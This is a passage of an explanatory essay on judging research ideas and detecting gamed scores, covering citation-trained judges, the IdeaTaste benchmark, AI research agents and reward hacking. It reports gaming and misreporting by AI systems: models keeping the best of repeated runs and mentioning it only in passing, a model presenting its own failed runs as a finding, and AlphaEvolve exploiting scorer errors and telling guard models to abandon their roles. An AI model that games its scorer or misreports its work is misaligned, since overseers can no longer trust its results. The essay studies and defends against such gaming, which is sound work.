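Suppose there are four ideas, which takes six comparisons. A beats all the others, B beats C and D, and C beats D.

| Idea | Wins | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | +1.34 |
| B | 2 | 2/3 | +0.45 |
| C | 1 | 1/3 | −0.45 |
| D | 0 | 0 | −1.34 |

Training then makes the generator more likely to write ideas like A and B. If the judge had wrongly preferred B to A, the two would have swapped rewards. The real system uses eight ideas and 28 comparisons, so one mistake changes an idea's reward by only 1/7. But more comparisons don't help if the judge has a general weakness for some kind of idea, because an idea of that kind will then win undeservedly again and again. (Training a generator against a judge tends to seek out such weaknesses.)

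The average reward in a tournament is always 1/2, since every comparison has one winner. Four poor ideas get the same average reward as four excellent ones, so a separate test is needed to tell whether the generator is improving.

Tong and colleagues trained two generators with the 4B judge, which scored 77.3%. For each of 200 new papers, they compared an idea from the trained generator with one from the same model before training. The larger generator won 81.5% of these comparisons. When an untrained copy of the judge supplied the rewards instead, the generator won 73.0%. A generator that had learned nothing would win about 50%, so training with the untrained judge produced a gain of 23 points, compared with 31.5 for the trained judge. On papers published after the training period, the win rates were 83.0% with the trained judge and 70.5% with the untrained one. Learning from citations therefore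 seems to have helped, but more than half of the improvement came from training on rewards from an ordinary language model.

The larger problem is that three other language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) decided the wins by voting on which idea would get more citations, and nobody carried out any of the ideas. Tong and colleagues defend the vote by pointing out that it picks the more cited of two published papers 84.4% of the time. But the model judges in Mishra and colleagues' study did much worse once models had written the problems. The same could easily happen with research ideas, especially because the generator writes its abstracts before there are any results. It can claim a large improvement without evidence, whereas such claims in the real abstracts used to train a judge were mostly backed by data.

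The experiment shows that training against one model's forecasts produces ideas that other models also predict will be cited, so the generator learned more than the quirks of its own judge. But all these models were trained on much the same text and may make the same mistakes. The trained generator also won 54.2% of its comparisons with the three larger models' own ideas, up from 30.3% before training, though those three models were also the voters. These results don't establish that the ideas would have more impact.

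### Comparing proposals with what people did next

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six language models the literature of a research area up to the end of 2025 and had them write proposals. It then compared the proposals with the papers that people published in the area between January and August 2026, instead of asking a model which idea was better. The study covered four areas of computer science, with a total of 11,566 papers from 2026, and the models wrote more than 90,000 proposals.

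The first measure compares reading lists. The overlap between a proposal and a paper is the number of sources they both cite, divided by the number that at least one of them cites. If a proposal cites 10 sources, a paper cites 20, and they share 5, the overlap is 5/25, or 0.2. Zhong and colleagues find the closest paper for each proposal and average the overlaps. They then do the reverse, finding the closest proposal for each paper. If the averages are a and b, the score is

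citation match = 2ab ÷ (a + b)

If near-identical proposals all resembled one paper, a would be high, but b would be low because the proposals would miss most of the other papers. With a = 0.12 and b = 0.04, the score is 0.06.

The second measure compares ideas. A language model summarises each document under five headings: type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan. Another model then checks, heading by heading, whether a paper from 2026 agrees with any of the five most similar proposals. Each heading has a weight of −log₂ p, where p is the share of 2026 papers that agree with another 2026 paper on that heading, so rarer agreements count for more.

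The table covers automated research, the smallest area, with 1,136 papers. The last two columns show the percentage of those papers that two of the models matched when Zhong and colleagues assigned the topics.

| Heading | Matched by another 2026 paper | Weight | Llama 4 Scout | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motivation | 38.3% | 1.4 | 14.1% | 4.8% |
| Problem | 19.1% | 2.4 | 5.3% | 3.4% |
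| Approach | 4.5% | 4.5 | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Research plan | 3.0% | 5.1 | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The type of contribution has little weight because most papers share the same type. If we leave it out, a paper whose motivation and problem match, but whose approach and plan don't, scores (1.4 + 2.4) ÷ 13.3, or about 0.28.

On average, the models reached about 26% of the human level on citations and 18% on ideas. The human level is how well the 2026 papers match each other. For ideas it is only 10% to 14%, so the models' proposals matched about 2% of what people went on to do.

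The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. Someone publishing in August 2026 might have read papers from January, which the models' frozen literature left out. In the larger areas, each human paper could also match any of thousands of others, whereas a standard set of proposals contained only 300. Zhong and colleagues tested the effect of size by having two of the models write as many proposals as there were papers. The scores rose slowly and then levelled off far below the human level.

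They conclude that models can find the directions people work on but seldom the concrete approaches. One of their examples concerns language models made of many parts called experts, which run slowly when the computer has to keep fetching experts from memory. The human researchers retrained the component that selects experts so that it would favour those already loaded. One AI proposal was to leave the model unchanged and predict which experts to fetch early. Another was to retrain the selector, so the models could sometimes find the right approach.

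The table supports the conclusion better for DeepSeek than for Llama. DeepSeek reached about a sixth of the human level on problems, but matched only one paper on research plans, compared with 34 for people. Llama's shortfall was more similar across problems and plans.

### Does matching the community reward conformity?

This kind of score seems to penalize originality, because an idea that nobody else has thought of won't match anything. It also gives full marks for predicting what people would have done anyway, even though such a prediction does little more than get them there sooner. Bessis's two definitions would probably have scored badly until other mathematicians took them up.

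Zhong and colleagues answer that the benchmark is descriptive. It measures whether a model anticipates a community's choices, and they say that a low match doesn't imply low quality. To see whether unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities, they had 11 experienced reviewers assess 192 documents, half of them proposals and half papers from 2026, without knowing the source of each. The table shows the average scores out of 100.

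| | Matched proposals | Papers they match | Unmatched proposals | Unmatched papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presentation | 59 | 60 | 58 | 65 |
| Feasibility | 66 | 74 | 61 | 76 |
| Expected success | 54 | 69 | 47 | 72 |
| Overall rating | 39 | 50 | 38 | 49 |

Reviewers expected the unmatched proposals to succeed least often, and Zhong and colleagues took this as a sign that they are weaker directions. The evidence is suggestive but thin. Matched and unmatched proposals differ by 8 points on expected success and only 1 on the overall rating, with 48 proposals in each group. Reviewers also labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-generated, against 39% of the papers, so the blinding only partly worked. And the papers describe finished projects, while ideas that fail early rarely become papers, which alone would make the papers look more likely to succeed.

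Averages also can't resolve the objection about originality. If one unmatched proposal in a thousand were the start of a new field, a sample of 48 would almost certainly miss it, and even if the sample included it, the average would hardly change.

The results for individual models give a better reason not to use matching as a reward. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas but got the lowest overall rating from the reviewers, 22.5. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got the highest rating of the six models, 46.9, close to the papers' 49.5. Yet in the runs where the agents could read each other's earlier proposals, DeepSeek matched the fewest ideas in all four areas. The exact ratings are uncertain because the reviewers rated only about 16 proposals per model, but training a generator to match human ideas could make its research worse even as its matching improves.

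Citation counts have a milder form of the same problem. Being typical doesn't raise a paper's count, since most papers get few citations, but an unusual paper can get a high count only after other researchers build on it.

### What happens when someone tries the ideas

The obvious way to test an idea is to carry it out. In an earlier study with more than 100 researchers in language processing, experts preferred the models' ideas to those of human researchers. Chenglei Si and colleagues ran a follow-up in which people carried out the ideas, and the models' advantage narrowed, according to Zhong and colleagues' summary of the two studies. This is a direct warning about Tong and colleagues' tournament, which compares ideas only at the stage when the models' ideas look best.

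In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested ideas and execution together by asking models to invent a new way of improving a language model after its initial training. The benchmark was SDPO, a recent human-designed method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. The two models in the main test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had never seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 hours of GPU time. Unlike in *IdeaTaste*, any method that improved the scores would count, even if it differed from the one people had found.

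Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading. Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after adjusting for how much its method slowed training, which was considerable, and excluding gains that broke the terms of the task. The method also seems to be copied from earlier ones. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. If scores vary randomly from run to run, the best of ten will average about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, even if the method has no effect. Transcripts show that the models recognised this. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", and its write-up mentioned them only in passing.

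Poor taste in ideas is only one possible explanation for these results. Carrying out a known idea was already difficult, since newer models that probably had the SDPO paper in their training data did not fully solve the task, and neither did Fable 5 when it had the text of the paper. SDPO is also a demanding standard, because it came from a project that worked. Many human attempts to invent a training method must fail, so a fairer comparison would give several human teams the same task and GPU time.

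In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central research questions of two unpublished conference papers. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of credit for model calls, and further credit for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results. One got 2 out of 6 overall and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, although the agents had done all the engineering without help.

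The agents' failures fit the pattern in *IdeaTaste*. They understood the questions and proposed directions close to those the human authors had taken. But they tested these ideas on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and concluded that the ideas were wrong. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their model-call credit unspent.

The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times. None of these reviews recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that human reviewers later found. The agents responded by adding caveats to the papers instead of changing the research. In this case, judging the work was easier for the models than acting on the judgement, so a better judge alone would not have been enough to improve the research.

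Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew an AI agent had written what they were reading. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But a second run on one of the papers, with a different model and different software, failed in nearly all the same ways.

Epoch AI found similar weaknesses when it tried models on its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that models can suggest promising research directions but struggle to design experiments that someone could run. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its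 employees. On research tasks, the models still had trouble picking out the key findings, and they preferred their own output to better human work. That preference is a particular concern for systems in which models judge ideas written by models.

### Taste without a proof checker

A judge of theorems can leave truth to the proof checker, but a judge of research ideas has to estimate truth and importance at once. An experiment can separate the two, but it is slower than a proof checker and much easier to get wrong. Kirgis and colleagues' agents rejected ideas because of bad tests, and Epoch's models accepted useless methods that had done well in tests by luck. A system that learns from its own experiments therefore needs someone or something to check that each experiment really tested the idea.

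Research ideas are probably more like definitions than theorems, because their value becomes clear mainly through later use. The scientific equivalent of Gangloff's provisional definitions is to run small pilot studies on many ideas and put more resources into those that do well. This seems sensible, but it only works if a failed pilot doesn't end the project, since the agents abandoned good directions after weak early results.

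Researchers can delete a lemma and rerun the prover to see how much it mattered, but they can't rerun a decade of science without one paper. Citation counts are closer to a raw count of a lemma's uses, because they give equal weight to papers that researchers could not have done the work without and papers they cite out of habit.

Delay is harder to avoid. If it took five years after each of STP's 48 rounds to see which ideas mattered, the training would take 240 years. Any practical system has to learn either from early signals, such as citations in the first year or two, or from old papers whose influence is already known.

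Old papers are good for training but poor for testing, because a current language model's training data includes what happened to them. New papers avoid this problem, but nobody yet knows their long-term impact. A language model trained only on text written before, say, 2010 could be tested on predicting which papers from 2010 would still matter fifteen years later. It would be weaker than current models because it had less training data, but its predictions could not rely on knowledge of the outcomes.

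Li and colleagues' argument for recording what mathematicians reject also applies to research ideas, perhaps more strongly, because failed projects are rarely published. Conference rejections are a poor substitute. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment in which two committees reviewed the same submissions to a major AI conference and disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A record of the ideas people tried and dropped, and why, would be more useful, and research groups could start keeping one now.

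## How to tell when a taste score is being gamed

Every score described so far is a proxy, so a hard search for high scores also finds candidates whose scores overstate their quality. Some arithmetic shows how much harm this can do.

### What selection does to an imperfect score

Suppose each of 10,000 candidate theorems has a true value, and its score is that value plus an independent error. Value and error are both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the score has a standard deviation of √2. The largest of 10,000 standard normal draws is about 3.85 on average, so the best score is about 3.85 × √2, or 5.4. Value and error contribute equally to the spread, so on average half of a high score is error, and the top-scoring theorem has a true value of about 2.7. That is lower than the highest true value in the pool (about 3.85) but far higher than that of a random candidate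 (0 on average).

Now suppose that one candidate in 1,000 also triggers a flaw in the scorer, which adds 10 points to its score and nothing to its value. About ten of the 10,000 candidates will do this and outscore all the others, so the search is choosing among those ten. The best of ten draws averages 1.54, so the winner scores about 10 + 1.54 × √2 = 12.2, more than double the winning score without the flaw. Its value is about 1.1, less than half that of the winner without the flaw.

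| Candidates searched | Value of winner, no flaw | Value of winner, with flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

A pilot with 100 candidates would probably look fine, because it has less than a 10% chance of including a flawed one. Results recover at a million candidates because about 1,000 of them are flawed, and some of those are also good. This recovery depends on every flaw adding exactly 10 points to the score. If a few candidates could gain 20, the search would select those instead.

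An imperfect score doesn't always lead to the same curve, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) also points out. A score that is too high by the same amount for every candidate still ranks them correctly. Errors do harm when searching can turn up more of them.

### Three kinds of error

*Honest error* is the random part of the score, and measuring again can reveal it. In the example without the flaw, a second measurement with a fresh error would lower the winner's score from 5.4 to about 2.7. Epoch AI caught models exploiting honest error by keeping the best of many near-identical training runs.

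A proxy can also fail outside the range where people checked it. For example, a learned judge may be trained on examples from one source, while the system it rewards produces things that were rare or absent there. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the judge then has to extrapolate and may do so wrongly. Measuring again with the same judge doesn't help much. In the example with the flaw, the winner's score would only fall from 12.2 to about 11.1.

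*Interference* means changing the scorer or the information it relies on. Eurisko's heuristic H59 did this by adding its name to other heuristics' discoveries. A good measure of value doesn't prevent interference if the system can edit the result.

### Exploited scorers in mathematical search

AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's successor to FunSearch, uses a language model to improve a program, as measured by a scorer that the user supplies. A team including Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and Tao tried it on 67 problems in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025). According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), it improved slightly on the best known solution to 23 of them and matched it on 36. But the team also observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon".

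In one problem, the goal was to find a function that overlaps as much as possible with shifted copies of itself, relative to the square of its total area. Mathematicians had proved that the score could not exceed 0.411, and the best known function reached 0.37. When AlphaEvolve was free to suggest any function, it always ended up with a highly irregular one that scored above the proved limit. The scorer estimated areas numerically, and AlphaEvolve exploited errors in the estimate. A simple way to do this is to put narrow spikes exactly where the computer takes its samples, so that it greatly overestimates the area under them. Without the proved limit, the result might have passed for a record, at least for a while. Georgiev and colleagues say they would now allow only step functions with fixed step sizes, whose areas a computer can calculate exactly.

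In another problem, about covering an n × n grid with tiles, AlphaEvolve was told to find a method for every n but was scored only on perfect squares. It found the best possible tiling for every perfect square, but its results on other sizes were uneven. The scores were correct, but they covered only part of the task.

Interference appeared in a logic puzzle where cheap language models played guards who lie or tell the truth under certain rules. AlphaEvolve had to find a $110 prize by questioning them. It soon found questions that logically guarantee the prize, but these earned only $83 on average because the guards misunderstood them. Clearer wording raised this to $94. AlphaEvolve then began telling the guards to abandon their roles, and eventually earned the full $110. The correct solution scored worse than the cheating one, so unreliable scoring can itself push a search towards interference.

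Bérczi (2026), in *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic*, found another loophole. He studied a process that repeatedly simplifies the singular points of a geometric shape, such as places where it crosses itself. To show that the process always ends, one looks for a measure of complexity that keeps falling. In the first few runs, AlphaEvolve's candidate functions received as an input the number of pieces the process had created so far. A function could therefore keep falling just by decreasing as that number grew, whatever happened to the shape. Bérczi removed this input and checked that identical inputs always gave identical outputs.

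A later candidate had no violations on 71 test cases, but he then found a counterexample to the general conjecture he had based on it. He expanded the tests to 100 harder cases, including the counterexamples, and AlphaEvolve found a new function that passed them all. This perfect score is better evidence than the earlier one, but it still covers only 100 cases.

### What happens when a model trains against a judge

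Learned judges have no proved limit on their scores, so gaming can't be detected by checking whether a score is impossible. In 2023, Gao and colleagues trained language models against one judge and tracked the score from another that played no part in the training. The second score rose and then fell, while the first kept improving. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the gap between the two scores grew predictably with the strength of the optimisation. Retraining the judge on new human feedback slowed this growth, but each round helped less than the one before.

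*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with the written rubrics that many developers now use. A model judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the weighted share it marked as met. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge from another company graded answers to separate test questions. It cost 20 times as much, too much to use for every training answer.

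On medical questions, both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. It then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell by 21.5 points from its peak. A constant bias in either judge can't explain this, because it would shift that judge's whole curve by the same amount. Yang and colleagues also found that the answers had become more repetitive and template-like, which suggests that the decline was real, though the stronger judge might also have made new kinds of mistakes as the answers changed.

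One way to reduce the problem is to ignore a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, so that the model cannot rely on satisfying any particular one. This is easy to do, but in the science run it only cut the fall from 21.5 points to 16.4 at best.

Legal questions with known answers give clearer evidence. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model whose reward rose in training while its accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points. The model went from right to wrong on 141 examples and from wrong to right on only 4. Its answers also became longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

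Tong and colleagues similarly trained their idea generator against a judge trained on citations. Research ideas have no answer key, so a decline like this could go unnoticed for years.

### How well models judge research ideas

Three studies from 2026 suggest that model judges make large errors on research ideas even before anyone trains a system to exploit them.

Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*, reconstructed the research questions behind 746 recent computer science papers. They had models read the earlier work each paper built on and write five questions of their own. Two experts and two model judges then compared GPT-5.5's questions with the papers' own questions in 50 cases and rated how non-obvious they were.

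| | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The comparison used the best of GPT-5.5's five questions, which favours the model. If all six questions were equally good and there were no ties, one of the five would beat the authors' question about 83% of the time (5/6). That could account for much of Gemini's preference for the model's questions, but it can't explain why the experts preferred the authors' questions. The experts found many of the generated questions narrow and too closely tied to the background papers.

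The two model judges agreed with each other in 52% of cases, but each agreed with an expert in only 22% to 40%. So agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right.

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can spot a badly designed study before anyone runs it. The researchers removed the results from 1,099 conference submissions, leaving proposals that they labelled sound or unsound based on the reviewers' scores. On average, 12 models approved 91.8% of the sound proposals but also 74.0% of the unsound ones. When told to be strict, they approved 36.2% and 19.9%, and GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal. The gap between the two rates hardly changed (17.8 points against 16.3), so the strict instructions mostly made the models reject more proposals of both kinds.

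The reviewers had seen the results, which may have influenced their scores. But when 12 researchers judged 327 of the proposals without seeing the results, the models still approved 64.8% of those the researchers considered unsound.

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose between two AI safety research proposals. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another researcher. With so few pairs, each model's figure is uncertain by about 10 points, and almost all the models were statistically close to guessing. Fable 5 scored higher, 69%, on a set of pairs that addressed different research questions.

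Judges also tend to avoid extreme ratings. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) found that models mostly gave ideas 3 or 4 out of 5 for novelty and seldom called one "not novel". Such a judge is little help in a search for the few exceptional ideas.

### Nine tests

No single test catches all three kinds of error, and the cheap tests miss different things from the expensive ones.

| Test | What it detects | What it misses | Cost |
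|---|---|---|---|
| Recompute scores with a scorer the system can't alter | Edited records and other interference | Flaws in the score itself | Low |
| Remove the library and rerun | A library that doesn't help | Whether anyone else would value its contents | One more full run |
| Give both versions equal computation | Gains that come from extra attempts | Results that are easy to get but worthless | As much computation as the library took to build |
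| Count reuse on new problems | Lemmas that fit only one problem | Trivial lemmas that appear everywhere | Low, once someone has found new problems |
| Use data from after the system's training | Memory of known results | Ideas that take years to catch on | Months or years of waiting |
| Score close variants | Reliance on wording, length or position | Flaws that all the variants share | Moderate, since people must check the variants |
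| Ask a second, independent judge | One judge's peculiarities | Mistakes that both judges make | Low for a model, high for a person |
| Have experts read the top-scoring items | Padded, empty or trivial results | Value that experts don't yet recognise | Hours of scarce time |
| Carry out a sample | Ideas that only sound good | Good ideas that someone carries out badly | Usually the highest |

Experts should read the top-scoring items because a search's mistakes concentrate there. In the example with the flaw, a random sample of 50 candidates would include no flawed ones 95% of the time, but nearly all of the ten highest scorers would be flawed.

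Even so, expert judgements are noisy. In Baig and colleagues' study, researchers' estimated agreement was 53% at first. It rose to 68% after they discussed the proposals in pairs and the team kept only the judgements made with strong confidence. A good test therefore needs more than a single quick opinion per item.

A second judge helps if it doesn't share the first judge's flaw. In the example, such a judge would give the winner about 1.1 instead of 12.2. A person, a proof or an experiment is usually a better second judge than another language model, which is more likely to share the flaw.

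A judge can be tested on variants of a theorem. Renaming the variables shouldn't change the score, but removing the main idea should. When Ho and colleagues planted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment in 100 sound proposals, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. So it notices glaring faults, but under the standard instructions it still approved about 35% of the unsound proposals in the main test. The variants need checking too, since Gangloff's program seemed to choose well among them mainly because of the text before each theorem.

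### Testing an invented system

Orchard is a hypothetical system that proposes lemmas in Lean, proves them, and stores those that a model judge rates highly. In six months, its library grows from 500 lemmas to 20,000. The lemmas' average rating rises from 5 to 8 out of 10, and Orchard goes from proving 40% of 1,000 test theorems to proving 55%. The numbers are invented, but each problem in this example either resembles one that researchers have found in real systems or could easily arise in one.

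Orchard's developers first check the judge's input, which includes a comment that Orchard writes above each lemma. They run a copy of the judge, outside Orchard's control, on the lemmas without comments. The new lemmas' average falls to 6.5, while the early ones stay at 5, so half of the improvement came from the comments. A second model judge, shown the comments, gives the new lemmas 7.8, so its score doesn't reveal the problem.

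A mathematician then reads the 20 highest-rated lemmas. Twelve have contradictory assumptions, such as that a prime number is both even and greater than 2. Anything follows from a contradiction, so Lean correctly accepts these lemmas, however striking their conclusions are. The developers write a program that looks for an example satisfying each lemma's assumptions, and it finds none for 3,000 lemmas. Some of those may have examples that are hard to find, so the mathematician checks a sample before anyone deletes them.

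Next, the developers run Orchard without its library but give it the same total computation, including the amount used to build the library. It then proves 52% of the test theorems, so 12 of the 15 points came from more computation and only 3 from the library. With the library, Orchard proves 70 theorems that it otherwise misses, and misses 40 that it otherwise proves. If the library made no difference, a split this uneven would happen less than 1% of the time, so the small gain is probably real.

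To find out where the taste score comes from, the developers count how often each lemma is used in proofs of 500 new theorems. Only 60 lemmas appear in two or more proofs. When they delete these 60 one at a time, 25 of the deletions change the results. Deleting single lemmas may miss pairs that can replace each other, so they also delete groups of similar lemmas together.

They then test the judge with variants. Eight times out of ten, it rates a special case about n = 17 as highly as the general theorem. The judge is evidently not measuring generality, so training Orchard against it for longer would probably produce more special cases.

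Finally, they offer the 25 useful lemmas to a new formalisation project, mixed with 25 random ones from the library, without saying which are which. A year later, they compare how often the project has used each group. This tests a sample of lemmas in practice and uses later data to judge the result. The random lemmas provide a baseline for how much use to expect without selection.

Orchard has probably found a couple of dozen useful lemmas, but no one could have identified them from the size of its library or its average rating. The developers would do better to reward lemmas for their effect on new proofs, and to keep some theorems hidden so that they can repeat the tests.

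### When the strange result is real

A real discovery can look just like an exploit, so a rule that rejected strange-looking functions could throw out both. AlphaEvolve used a highly irregular function to cheat in the overlap problem, but it also set a record in a related problem with a highly irregular function, a step function with 50,000 pieces that Georgiev and colleagues found difficult even to plot. That function raised a known lower bound from 0.889 to 0.961, though other researchers had reached 0.902 in the meantime.

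The best way to test a suspicious score is to measure the same candidate differently. If the score falls sharply when the computer takes more samples, it was probably an artefact. In a problem about packing thin triangles into a small area, Georgiev and colleagues calculated the areas with geometry software and checked them separately by dense sampling, and AlphaEvolve's irregular arrangements still beat a well-known construction. A proof is even better. In a different problem, AlphaEvolve found a general construction, a second AI system proved that it works, and a third formalized the proof in Lean.

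Proof settles whether a result is true but not whether it matters, and tests of whether it matters are much less reliable. Suppose that candidates with suspiciously high scores include one real discovery for every 100 exploits, and that each test passes 90% of discoveries and 5% of exploits. A candidate that passes one test then has a 15% chance of being real, because 0.9 discoveries pass on average for every 5 exploits. The chance rises to 76% if it passes two independent tests and 98% if it passes three.

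If a real discovery passes each test 90% of the time and the tests are independent, it will pass all nine only 39% of the time (0.9⁹), so requiring a perfect record would discard most real discoveries. It is better to choose two or three tests that fail for different reasons, and to treat one failure as grounds for another test. Two similar model judges are not independent, so this arithmetic does not apply to them.

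Experts may dismiss an unfamiliar idea as worthless, so their opinions need particular care here. Lenat at first dismissed AM's numbers with unusually many divisors. In Zhong and colleagues' blind review, one reviewer gave a published 2026 paper 25 out of 100 and guessed that an AI had written it, while an AI proposal got 75 from a reviewer who took it for a human paper. Publication doesn't make the first idea good, but these scores show that a single review is weak evidence of an idea's quality.

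Tests of what a strange candidate can do should therefore count for more than tests of how it looks. Developers can keep a new definition provisionally, as Gangloff suggests. If it fails, they can store it with the reason and rerun the tests when the library has grown or they have a better judge.
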